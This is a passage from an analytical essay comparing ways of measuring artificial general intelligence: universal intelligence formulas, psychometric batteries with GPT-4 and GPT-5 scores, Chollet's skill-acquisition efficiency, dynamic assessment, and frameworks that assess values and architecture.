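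The proof shows that the formula cannot exclude these machines, so testers have to exclude them by their own judgement. Since no sensible tester would choose them, the proof does not show that sensible testers would disagree much about which agents are intelligent. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one, but somebody would then have to choose the standard. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural machine from how readily such machines simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

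The best reply to the objection is an experiment that predates the proof. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs in a language with eight basic commands and used each program as an environment. Longer programs were less likely to be generated, so the sampling supplied the weighting without anyone calculating K. They discarded programs that ran too long.

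Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 programs. An agent that acted at random scored zero, and the learning programs ranked in the order the researchers expected. A practical approximation of AIXI scored highest in the longest trials but not in shorter ones, because it learnt slowly. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or reversed the order of rewards and observations. But these were minor changes to one machine, and they call the result a single data point. It makes the objection less worrying for simple machines of that type, but doesn't show that very different machines would give similar results.

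Legg and Veness also explain that a machine modelled on a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, while one modelled on a language of logical rules would favour those good at logic. A more elaborate machine might resemble the real world, so that each problem counted in proportion to how likely an agent was to meet it. That seems the most sensible choice if the aim is to predict how a system will cope with new tasks. But somebody would have to decide which problems the real world contains and how common they are, and a universal formula was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

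Others would abandon the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting the environments. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects to treating intelligence as a property of software alone, because what a program achieves also depends on the hardware and the world around it. Bennett raises the same objection to Chollet's measure of learning, which also uses Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett instead counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some extra ones. This needs no weights, but it cannot rank two systems when each can do something the other can't, as is usually the case with a person and a language model.

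Legg and Hutter themselves also wondered whether people would score well, because much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses. Legg and Veness describe a related test, by other researchers, in which people did no better than a simple learning program. They suspect that its randomly structured environments suited algorithms better than people. If so, the test did not measure what people usually mean by general intelligence, because people are the standard example of it.

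### A battery made for people

Psychologists have a more practical way to choose tasks, which is to use a psychometric battery, a collection of tests that measure different mental abilities. In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) prefers batteries to single challenges such as making coffee or starting a successful business. Passing one task is poor evidence that a system can adapt to others, and a single challenge provides no way to compare two systems that both fail.

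The battery proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The model has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities beneath those. Most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow this model. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities, give each a maximum of 10 points and add up the results. They count a system that scores 100 points, or 100%, as an AGI.

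| Ability | One of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
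| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of these tasks are easy for an educated adult. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. To test storage, an examiner gives the system some information and asks about it later, perhaps after a weekend. Both models started each conversation afresh, so they couldn't recall anything from earlier ones.

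Developers can work around this by putting a long record of earlier work into the model's working memory, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. This complaint is slightly odd in a theory based on performance. If a system can tell you about the film you showed it last weekend, it doesn't seem to matter that it looked up a transcript. Their best answer is that the workaround becomes expensive to run and eventually fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. That is itself a prediction about performance, which examiners can check by setting longer tasks.

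Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions. Examiners can therefore use the best tests available at the time, and a leaked set of questions does less damage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two examiners can also give the same system different scores. A difference of a few points between systems may therefore be due more to the examiners than to the systems.

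Legg and Hutter doubted in 2007 that human intelligence tests would work for machines, because the tests rely on the assumption that the person taking them is not just a collection of specialised algorithms, each written for one type of question. That assumption is safe for people, but a machine could have one program for number sequences and another for verbal analogies, and get a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless at anything else.

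Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by advising examiners to reword questions and add similar but distinct ones. They also usually treat success on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions should detect a system that has memorised answers. They are less likely to detect one that its developers trained separately for each of the ten abilities, because that system can do the tasks in the battery and the doubt is whether it can do others.

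The published totals are also old. In August 2026 the project's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still featured scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and models have improved greatly since. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November and found it "almost" AGI, which Mollick defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. The model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations (falsehoods stated as fact). GPT-5 earned none of the battery's 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, so a current model would probably do better there. However, Mollick did not use the battery, and an impression from everyday use doesn't give Fable 5.2 a score on it.

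### Can strengths make up for a zero?

A system that scores 90% in nine of the ten abilities and zero in the tenth averages 81%, the same as a system that scores 81% in all ten. If the missing ability is long-term memory, the first system might perform brilliantly for an hour but be unable to hold down a job. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

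In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) would instead change how the total is calculated, arguing that an ordinary average lets excellence in one ability compensate for failure in another. The geometric mean allows less compensation. For ten scores, it is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. The first system's total falls from 81% to 0%, while the second's stays at 81%.

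Both averages belong to a family called generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

The number p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more severely still. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati does not choose a single value but averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. Applied to the CHC scores, the method gives these percentages:

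| Way of averaging | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| Intermediate (p = 0.5) | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure (all p from −1 to 1) | 7 | 24 |

The 58 comes from an earlier version of the scores. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. It is 16 because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation stable. If that number were a million times smaller, the same scores would give a geometric mean of about 4. Fourati's combined measure depends much less on this choice, but anyone who quotes the geometric mean alone should say what replaced the zeros.

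Fourati argues that the combined measure is more realistic because it comes closer to the models' scores on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to what two versions of the model scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on a different benchmark. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and harder puzzles would have made an even lower measure look right.

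A better argument is that abilities depend on each other. People need working memory to reason and long-term memory to learn, so a serious weakness in one ability can limit the others. This is a reason to expect poor results on complex tasks, which examiners can test directly, but it doesn't show that a zero for one ability should make the overall score zero. After an accident, someone might be unable to form lasting memories but still reason and talk as well as before. They have lost something important, but a score of zero for general intelligence would describe them poorly.

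The choice of average therefore raises the same difficulty as the choice of reference machine. GPT-5's results can yield 58%, 24% or 0% depending on the average, and we cannot determine from the results which one to use. An employer who needs a system to work alone for months might reasonably want a severe penalty for poor memory, while someone who wants help with separate questions might not.

### Profiles instead of a total

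Burnell and colleagues give no total score in Google DeepMind's framework, so they don't have to choose an average. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

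Testing would have three stages. Examiners would first give the system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that they could not end up in training data. An independent third party would audit the tasks and results. The tasks would vary in difficulty and format, because a system's score may depend more on how it handles, say, multiple-choice questions than on how well it reasons.

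Next, a large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, the examiners would work out what percentage of these people the system outperformed in each faculty. This comparison is an advantage over the CHC battery, whose scores rest on examiners' judgements of what a well-educated adult can do.

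According to Burnell and colleagues, a system whose profile falls below the human median in one or more faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses. But half of all people are below the median in any given faculty, so by this standard at least half of all people have significant cognitive weaknesses too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. The faculties are related in people, so the true proportion must be higher, but a system that passed this test would still have a more even profile than most people in the comparison group. Chen and colleagues would say that a requirement ordinary people fail is too strict for general intelligence. It may still be a good requirement for a machine meant to replace many different people.

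Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up a historical event online, a question about that event tests its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues suggest deciding for each test whether to allow tools, and giving people the same ones. The harness, the software through which the model takes the test, can also affect the score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with the standard harness, but 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A profile would need to specify the harness as well as the model.

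Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties and treat it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total. Burnell and colleagues also leave out a system's tendencies, such as taking risks or acting on particular values, which they would measure separately alongside its abilities.

So far the paper offers only a plan for a test, with profiles of three invented systems and no real ones. Burnell and colleagues call the list of faculties a starting point and say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. For instance, a system that cannot plan will probably struggle with long projects, but nobody has established how low its planning score must be before the projects fail. Burnell and colleagues also warn that a task may not isolate the faculty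 it is meant to measure.

Many of the tests the framework needed did not exist when Burnell and colleagues announced it in March 2026. They identified five faculties, half of the proposed profile, as having the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five.

### Learning as something to perform

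Both batteries test learning as well as existing knowledge. Besides memory storage, the CHC battery includes a card-sorting task in which the system must infer an unstated rule from being told whether each choice was right. GPT-5 scored zero on this task. Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning to test, including learning by watching others, by practising and from rewards. Their memory tests would cover remembering to do something later and discarding outdated information. Universal intelligence depends even more on learning, because an agent has to discover the goal of each environment.

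All of these are still tests of performance, because the examiner presents something new and scores what the system does afterwards. Someone who thinks general intelligence includes the ability to learn can therefore accept a performance test, provided it contains enough tasks of this kind.

Neither battery records how much preparation a system has had, which Chollet would want to know. Two systems might get the same score for card sorting even if one has practised on thousands of similar games and the other has never seen one.

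## The case for measuring how a system learns

Skill at chess is a fair sign of general intelligence in people, because a person who plays well must have learnt to, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that the same is not true of machines, because a machine can play well without being good at learning.

### Two ways to buy a skill

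Developers can, as Chollet puts it, "buy" a skill for a machine with prior knowledge or with training data.

If an engineer works out how to solve an IQ test question and writes the solution as a program, the program will answer correctly, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. The chess program Deep Blue was a larger example. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell expected that a machine would need planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess, since people do. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without most of these abilities, and neither the program nor what its makers had learnt was much use outside similar board games.

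Data can replace the engineer's insight. Chollet imagines a program with a table of situations and the right response to each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and copies its response. The program barely generalises, but if its developers can generate unlimited data, as they can for a video game, they can fill the table densely enough to reach any level of skill. Adding entries improves its play but not its ability to handle situations unlike those in the table.

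Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. The system had also learnt only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

This is a wider problem than contamination, because a system can acquire a skill from enough training data without having seen the test questions. Chollet thought that the deep-learning models of 2019 worked much like the table. He allowed that their successors might generalise better, but said high scores alone could not show this if the developers had unlimited data.

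### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet therefore wants to measure how efficiently a system gains skill, and he gives a formula for it. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Skill is the system's average score in new situations after training. The other three quantities use K, the Kolmogorov complexity from Legg and Hutter's formula. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and let K(S | X) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X.

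- **Generalisation difficulty** is K(S | T, start) ÷ K(S), where T is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training and "start" is the system before training. It is the share of the solution that neither T nor the untrained system supplies. If the training solution also works in the test, the difficulty is 0.
- **Priors** are [K(S) − K(S | start)] ÷ K(S), the share of the solution that the system had before training.
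- **Experience** adds up, over every step of training, how much the new data could have told the system about S, and divides the total by K(S). It leaves out irrelevant data and anything the system has already absorbed.

A small example shows why difficulty matters. Suppose a program is trained on two numbers, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails if −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stored both numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Handling unexpected cases can require information that looked useless during training.

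Now suppose that three systems all reach 90% on the same task. The numbers are invented, because nobody can compute the real ones.

| System | Examples used | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0045 |
| C | 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.047 |

A starts with a tenth of the solution, and each of its ten examples offers another 4%. B needs 10,000 examples, each of which still offers 1% of the solution on average, so its experience comes to 100 and its score is 200 times lower than A's. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because a test after 10,000 examples usually contains fewer surprises, which lowers the difficulty. C also needs only ten examples, but its developers built in nine-tenths of the solution. Its score under the formula is about a twentieth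 of A's, although an examiner who counted only examples would think the two equally intelligent.

The full formula also weights each task's contribution by how much we value the task, then averages over tasks and over the courses of training the system might have had. A system scores lower if it reaches the required skill after only some of those courses of training.

Chollet accepts that somebody has to choose the tasks, as with Legg and Hutter's formula. He thinks human intelligence is general only in the way that human fitness is. A very fit person can climb mountains and swim across lakes but can't survive on Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Chollet therefore rejects a universal scale and would compare machines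 with people on tasks that matter to people.

### Test, teach and test again

Psychologists worried that test scores could hide children's abilities long before anyone had a similar worry about machines. *Dynamic Instruction for and Assessment of Developing Expertise in Four Ethnic Groups* (Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues, 2007) describes two hypothetical boys in Caracas, Alberto and Javier, who were born with nearly the same capacities. Alberto goes to expensive private schools and then to university. Javier grows up in a slum, has to earn money on the streets and drops out by the fifth grade. Alberto would do far better on any conventional test, and the scores would not show that the boys were born with similar capacities.

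Dynamic assessment tries to measure how people learn by teaching them during the test. It owes much to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in the gap between what children can do alone and what they can do with help. Resing (2013), in *Dynamic Testing and Individualized Instruction*, quotes his view that the best level for teaching a child is a "more helpful clue" to intellectual progress than mental age. The psychologist Reuven Feuerstein later built the Learning Potential Assessment Device to find weaknesses in a child's thinking that teachers could then repair.

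Examiners usually work in one of two ways. Some give a test, teach the child and test again, and treat the improvement as a measure of learning potential. Others give increasingly explicit hints after each mistake and count how many the child needs.

There is evidence that measuring how a system learns predicts more than ordinary tests do, but it is uneven. Dixon, Oxley and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development*, reviewed 18 studies of children learning to read. After allowing for ordinary test scores, dynamic tests of sounding out words and hearing the sounds in them explained between 1% and 21% of the variation in how much children's accuracy improved. They also describe an earlier review of 24 studies across several school subjects, in which dynamic and ordinary tests predicted later achievement about equally well, but the two together predicted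 it better than ordinary tests alone.

A more recent experiment was less encouraging. Büchli, Beckmann and Troche (2026), in *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*, gave 279 Swiss schoolchildren puzzles about rotating and moving shapes. One group got no feedback. The others got up to four levels of help after their mistakes, from a computer or a person, starting with a suggestion to try again and ending with the answer. Two weeks later, both groups that got help did better than the group that didn't, and the children helped by a person did best. But the tests with feedback predicted school grades no better than the test without it. In an exploratory analysis that left out children with high grades, there was a hint of an advantage for the computer version. Frey and Niileksela (2026), in *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*,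 still treat it as an open question whether dynamic tests like these add anything to ordinary scores.

Part of the difficulty is that people need opportunities to realise their potential. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, give the example of Olivia, who is struggling at school but learns well during a dynamic assessment. If her school doesn't change how it teaches her, she will probably keep struggling, and a prediction that she would improve will fail even if the assessment was right. This is a reasonable explanation for the failure, but it also makes claims about potential hard to refute. Elliott and colleagues are more critical of the hope of repairing weak thinking processes, because gains in the laboratory have rarely carried over to the classroom.

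These modest results may understate how useful a measure of learning would be for machines. Classmates have had many of the same lessons, so their scores on an ordinary test are already some evidence of how well each of them learns. Scores are weaker evidence of this when people's opportunities to learn differ more, and AI systems can differ in their preparation far more than Alberto and Javier do.

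In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues propose something like dynamic assessment for machines. They object that most AI tests measure a system at a single moment, although a general-purpose system has to change to cope with new situations. They would plot performance against training time and measure how much the system retains, whether new learning interferes with old, and whether learning one skill speeds up learning the next, as knowing how to drive one vehicle helps with another.

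### Adaptation with limited resources

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. In his view, an intelligent system needs to learn because it always has to act before it has all the relevant facts or the time to consider them, and then adjust when it learns more. Bennett describes Wang's own program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), as drawing conclusions from incomplete and uncertain evidence and revising them as new information arrives. A complete table of stored answers would not count as intelligent on Wang's definition, since it never has to adapt.

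Wang's limits include time and computing power, while Chollet's formula counts only information. Chollet mentions efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk as possible additions, and Bennett also wants to count energy.

Bennett accepts Wang's definition and uses it to set a standard for AGI: the system must adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would have to decide what to investigate, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and judge when to stop exploring and use what it knows. This standard is more demanding than Chollet's because a scientist needs motives and some independence to find examples, while Chollet's learner can wait for a teacher to supply them.

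Bennett also argues that efficiency matters even when data is plentiful, because a model that learns more from the same data should handle unusual cases at least as well as a less efficient one. In Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic, programs that selected the least restrictive rule consistent with the data generalised 110% to 500% better than programs that selected the simplest one. This fits Chollet's number line example, in which the simplest rule failed, though binary arithmetic is very different from the problems a scientist faces.

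Bennett wrote in 2025 that large models such as GPT-4 struggle with novelty "and always will", because there are by definition few examples of anything new. "Always" already looks too strong, given how much models have since improved at difficult mathematics. Inefficient learners can apparently do quite well on unfamiliar problems with enough data and computing power, although they may need much more of both than a person would.

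### Models that stop learning

A language model learns by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs. Developers normally fix the weights before release, so the model may then work for millions of people without that work changing them.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which systems learn from rewards), and his former student Khurram Javed think this is a basic flaw. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulation of it, so whatever a system learns is an approximation that it has to keep correcting. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton judges, without having measured it, that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

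One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills when it trains on new ones. Sutton calls it "totally curable" and thinks the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method he and Javed favour, can cure it. If he is right, today's models have fixed weights because of how developers build them, not because of a permanent limit on what neural networks can do.

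Chollet's framework separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which performs the task. For a neural network that plays a game, Chollet counts the training process as the intelligent system and the finished network as the skill program. On that reading, a high score from a model with fixed weights is evidence more about the process that made the model, and perhaps about its developers, than about the model itself.

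But fixed weights don't prevent all learning. A 2026 model can pick up a rule from a few examples in its instructions, and its harness can save notes for the next session. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when its harness preserved its reasoning between requests. Sutton and Javed, however, want a system that keeps getting better at its work for years, and a short test can't show whether notes are enough for that. An examiner could give a system the same kind of work for several months and see whether it improved.

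### When did the learning start?

Chollet admits that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. It is nearly impossible for a model trained on much of the internet, because one would have to know how much of that text was relevant to each task.

Another problem is deciding when to start counting. Suppose a language model learns a new card game from ten examples in its instructions. If we start with those examples, everything it learnt from the internet counts as priors, which can never exceed 1 because a system can't start with more than the whole solution. If we start when its weights were still random, the same reading counts as experience, which has no maximum. Say the skill is 0.9, the difficulty is 0.25, the ten examples supply 0.25 of experience and the model's earlier reading gives it priors of 0.5. Its score is then 0.3. If we instead treat the earlier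 reading as 100 units of slow and repetitive experience, the score falls to about 0.002, even though the model has done the same thing.

Humans pose the same problem, since evolution prepared our brains over a very long time and nobody counts that as practice. Chollet classes what we inherit as priors: a basic grasp of objects, other agents and their goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. He proposes using tasks that need only this knowledge, as the ARC-AGI puzzles are designed to do, and comparing only systems with similar priors. He adds that a system with more extensive priors should not take such a test. If training on internet text counts as acquiring priors, this rules out a fair comparison between people and any large language model.

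The human case also suggests that a system's history can be a poor guide to what it can do now. A model might need a vast amount of text to learn how to learn, then pick up new games as quickly as a person does. Someone predicting how it will handle the next game should care more about how quickly it learns now than about how inefficient its training was.

How a system learns doesn't always matter. A hospital that needs a program to read X-rays will want to know how often it is right, and has little reason to prefer one that learnt from fewer X-rays. Chollet agrees that task performance is a good measure when the task, as specified, is all that anyone wants from the system. He thinks it fails when the system has to deal with situations its makers didn't plan for. The hospital might start to care about how the program learns when it buys a new kind of scanner.

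### Learning is also something we infer

Supporters of the performance view can reply that a test of learning is still a test of performance, and that their own batteries include such tests. Sternberg and colleagues complain that conventional tests reveal a person's capacity only through performance, but a dynamic test also measures performance, twice, and compares the results. Bieger and colleagues likewise define evaluation as getting information about a system by observing its behaviour.

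Misleading performances can affect a test of learning too. Sternberg and a colleague once gave reasoning problems to second-graders at a school that taught in English in the morning and Hebrew in the afternoon. Several got every problem wrong because the researchers tested them in the afternoon, when they were used to reading from right to left, and they read the problems backwards. A child who misreads the first of two tests for a similar reason and then discovers the mistake will seem to have learnt a great deal between them.

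The numerator of Chollet's formula for intelligence includes the skill a system shows, which an examiner can observe. The denominator depends on what the system knew beforehand and what its training exposed it to, which the examiner cannot determine from the system's answers. To find that out, the examiner would need either the developers' records or a task so unfamiliar that no earlier practice could have helped.

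## The case for assessing values and architecture separately

A language model with fixed weights stops learning because its developers stop training it, but animals can stop for other reasons. He and colleagues suggest that a monkey able to climb trees and gather fruit may learn little else because nothing else seems worth the effort. A test of its skills would not reveal this reason. The researchers therefore want to know what an agent can do, what it cares about, and how its mind connects the two.

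### Skills, values and architecture

The (C, U, V) framework has a letter for each of these.

- U is the agent's set of skills, such as recognising objects, reading or moving an arm. He and colleagues call them potential functions. Each takes in a scene and produces an output, as a neural network might produce the word "stove" from a photograph. A skill counts as active only if its accuracy is above some threshold.
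- V is the agent's set of value functions. Each measures how far a situation serves something the agent cares about, such as health, wealth or peace.
- C is the cognitive architecture, the modules that choose values and skills, interpret the scene and set tasks.

An agent's state at any moment is a point in the space of all possible combinations of the three components, and over its lifetime the agent follows a path through that space. An agent that reaches human level in all three is called a "Tong Agent", after the Chinese character for "general".

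In reinforcement learning, "value" instead means the reward a system can expect from a given situation onwards. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the (C, U, V) paper, contrasts this with lasting preferences that do not depend on the task, such as preferring tidiness to mess. The difference matters when researchers report finding "value" inside a model. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes an internal signal for whether a language model is on the right track. This is value in the reinforcement-learning sense and does not show that the model has lasting preferences.

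In He and colleagues' account, people first look after themselves, then begin to care about reputation and responsibility to others, and finally about the good of the group. New values give people reasons to learn new skills. For instance, someone who starts to care about reputation has a reason to learn to guess what other people are thinking.

This order resembles the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, by Meltem Subasioglu and Nevzat Subasioglu, notes that research offers only limited support for a strict order. The paper favors the approach of MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture in which all the needs act at once with different weights. The (C, U, V) framework could easily adopt this approach, because its architecture can already choose several values at the same time.

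### A hungry agent in a kitchen

He and colleagues explain how the parts work together with the example of a hungry agent in a kitchen.

1. A value selector picks what matters now. For a hungry agent this is probably food, but the choice also depends on a profile of the agent's inclinations. A very diligent agent might put its work first and stay hungry.
2. A skill selector chooses skills that could help, such as vision to find food, language to read a recipe and movement to open the refrigerator.
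3. The agent uses these skills to build a parse graph, a diagram in which the nodes are things and the links are relationships between them. The pot is on the stove, and the stove heats the pot. An agent with poor skills might include both objects but miss that one heats the other.
4. A planner imagines future parse graphs that would score higher on the chosen value, such as one with a hot meal in it. The agent could get there by cooking from scratch or by microwaving something ready-made.
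5. Getting from the present graph to a future one is a task. The agent works out a series of actions, carries them out and updates the graph as it goes, perhaps because it has sliced a vegetable or found that an ingredient is missing.
6. The agent learns from two kinds of feedback. A task reward reflects how well it did the task, for example how evenly it chopped the vegetables. Value feedback reflects how far the result serves what the agent cares about. A perfectly executed but unhealthy meal could do well on the task and badly on health.

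A cooking benchmark gives an agent the task of cooking, so it cannot show whether the agent would have thought to cook without being told.

He and colleagues also define two ideals. An agent has *cognitive completeness* for a scene if, with the right settings, its architecture could produce every parse graph that a person might reasonably form of that scene. They say "reasonably" because people could do almost anything in a kitchen, including dismantle it. An agent has *task completeness* if it can find every future graph that would increase its values, and a path to the one it is aiming for. The definition sets no time limit, so the agent may fail many times first.

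These ideals are hard to test. No number of successes would confirm either, and a failure would not refute them, because the agent might have succeeded with other settings or more time. Someone also has to decide which ways of seeing a kitchen are reasonable.

### Why learning stops

He and colleagues use the term "stopping problem" for the question of where an agent's development ends. The name is an analogy with the halting problem in computing, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. They use monkeys to show how each part of an agent can limit the agent's development.

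Limits on skills are the most familiar. A monkey cannot learn to fly because it has no wings, however useful flying would be. Values set the limit when a monkey could learn more but has no reason to. Most monkeys stop improving once they can feed themselves and reproduce, but a few want mates or territory badly enough to learn to fight and eventually challenge the leader. Architecture sets the limit when the monkey's mind cannot select a higher value or combine its skills into a new kind of task.

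Two agents can have the same skills today but develop very different ones later. For example, two household robots might cook and clean equally well, but one only wants to finish its chores, while the other also cares whether the people in the house are safe, and so it learns first aid. Their scores would be identical in the first month and differ a year later. Even a test of learning could miss this difference if the examiner chose the lessons, because both robots might learn first aid equally fast when told to.

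This is the best argument for assessing values, but it is not always clear which limit an agent has reached. He and colleagues say that monkeys could rub sticks together but do not recognise the value of making fire and cannot work out that rubbing sticks leads to it. A monkey that understood fire might want it for reasons it already has, such as food and safety. In that case, monkeys' values would not need to change, and what they lack is an understanding of cause and effect, which belongs with skills.

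### What the convergence results prove

He and colleagues also treat the stopping problem mathematically. They represent an agent's architecture, skills and values as a list of numbers, z, and examine whether z eventually settles down. The answer depends on the rule by which z changes, and they work out three cases, assuming a rule for each.

In the linear case, dz/dt = Az, where A is a fixed symmetric matrix whose entries measure how strongly each part of the agent affects the others. The solution is z(t) = e^(At) z(0). The system converges if all the eigenvalues of A, which are the growth rates along its main directions, are negative. For example, if z is a single number and A = −0.5, z shrinks by about 39% per unit of time.

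The numbers representing the agent's skills and values shrink towards zero. Taken literally, this means that an agent whose learning converges in this way ends up with no skills and no values. The numbers make more sense as distances from some final state, but then the final state is an assumption of the mathematics. The mathematics also gives every agent that follows the same rule the same final state, wherever it started, so two such agents cannot end up different.

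The next case assumes that changes spread through the agent like heat through a network, so that dz/dt = −Lz, where L describes the connections. He and colleagues approximate the state at time T by taking K small steps, and prove that the error is at most

(T‖L‖ × ‖z(0)‖ / 2K) × (e^(T‖L‖) − 1).

The bars stand for size. Doubling the number of steps halves this limit on the error. The result measures the accuracy of a method of calculation, not how far any agent can develop.

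The last case assumes that the agent always moves in the direction that most quickly reduces some quantity F, like a ball rolling down the steepest slope. F can then never rise, so if it has a lower limit, it must settle toward a fixed value. The agent might still drift, but under a further condition on the shape of the slope, it comes to rest at a local minimum, the bottom of a valley. F can have many such valleys, so agents that start in different places can end up in different ones. He and colleagues also prove that if two agents start very close together near a saddle point, which is like a mountain pass, at least one of them will move away from it.

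That fits the idea that similar agents can have different futures, but it does not show that real ones do. Developers often use a version of this downhill rule to train a neural network's skills, but He and colleagues offer no evidence that a whole agent, with its values and architecture, follows any of the three rules. They also do not say how to measure F for a monkey or a machine.

### The Tong test

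Peng and colleagues propose a test of values as well as skills. They think a test of AGI should cover five characteristics:

- infinite tasks, meaning that the system can handle an unlimited range of tasks that nobody defined in advance;
- self-driven task generation, so that it can decide what to do without detailed instructions;
- value alignment, meaning that its values agree with those of human society;
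- causal understanding, including of physical and social rules;
- embodiment, meaning that it acts through a real or virtual body.

Their argument for infinite tasks is that if 100 tasks are too few to make a system general, so are 101, and so on for any number. The same reasoning would show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. Their examples are more convincing. A household robot might come across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside spilt coffee, or a small child asking for sharp scissors. Its makers cannot list every such situation, so it needs some way of deciding what matters.

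The test would take place in simulated 3D rooms, which people would join through virtual reality. A task is a change from one set of states to another, such as from an empty cup to a full one. Software would generate new tasks by combining objects, people and situations. Peng and colleagues accept that the examiners would still use only a finite sample of these tasks.

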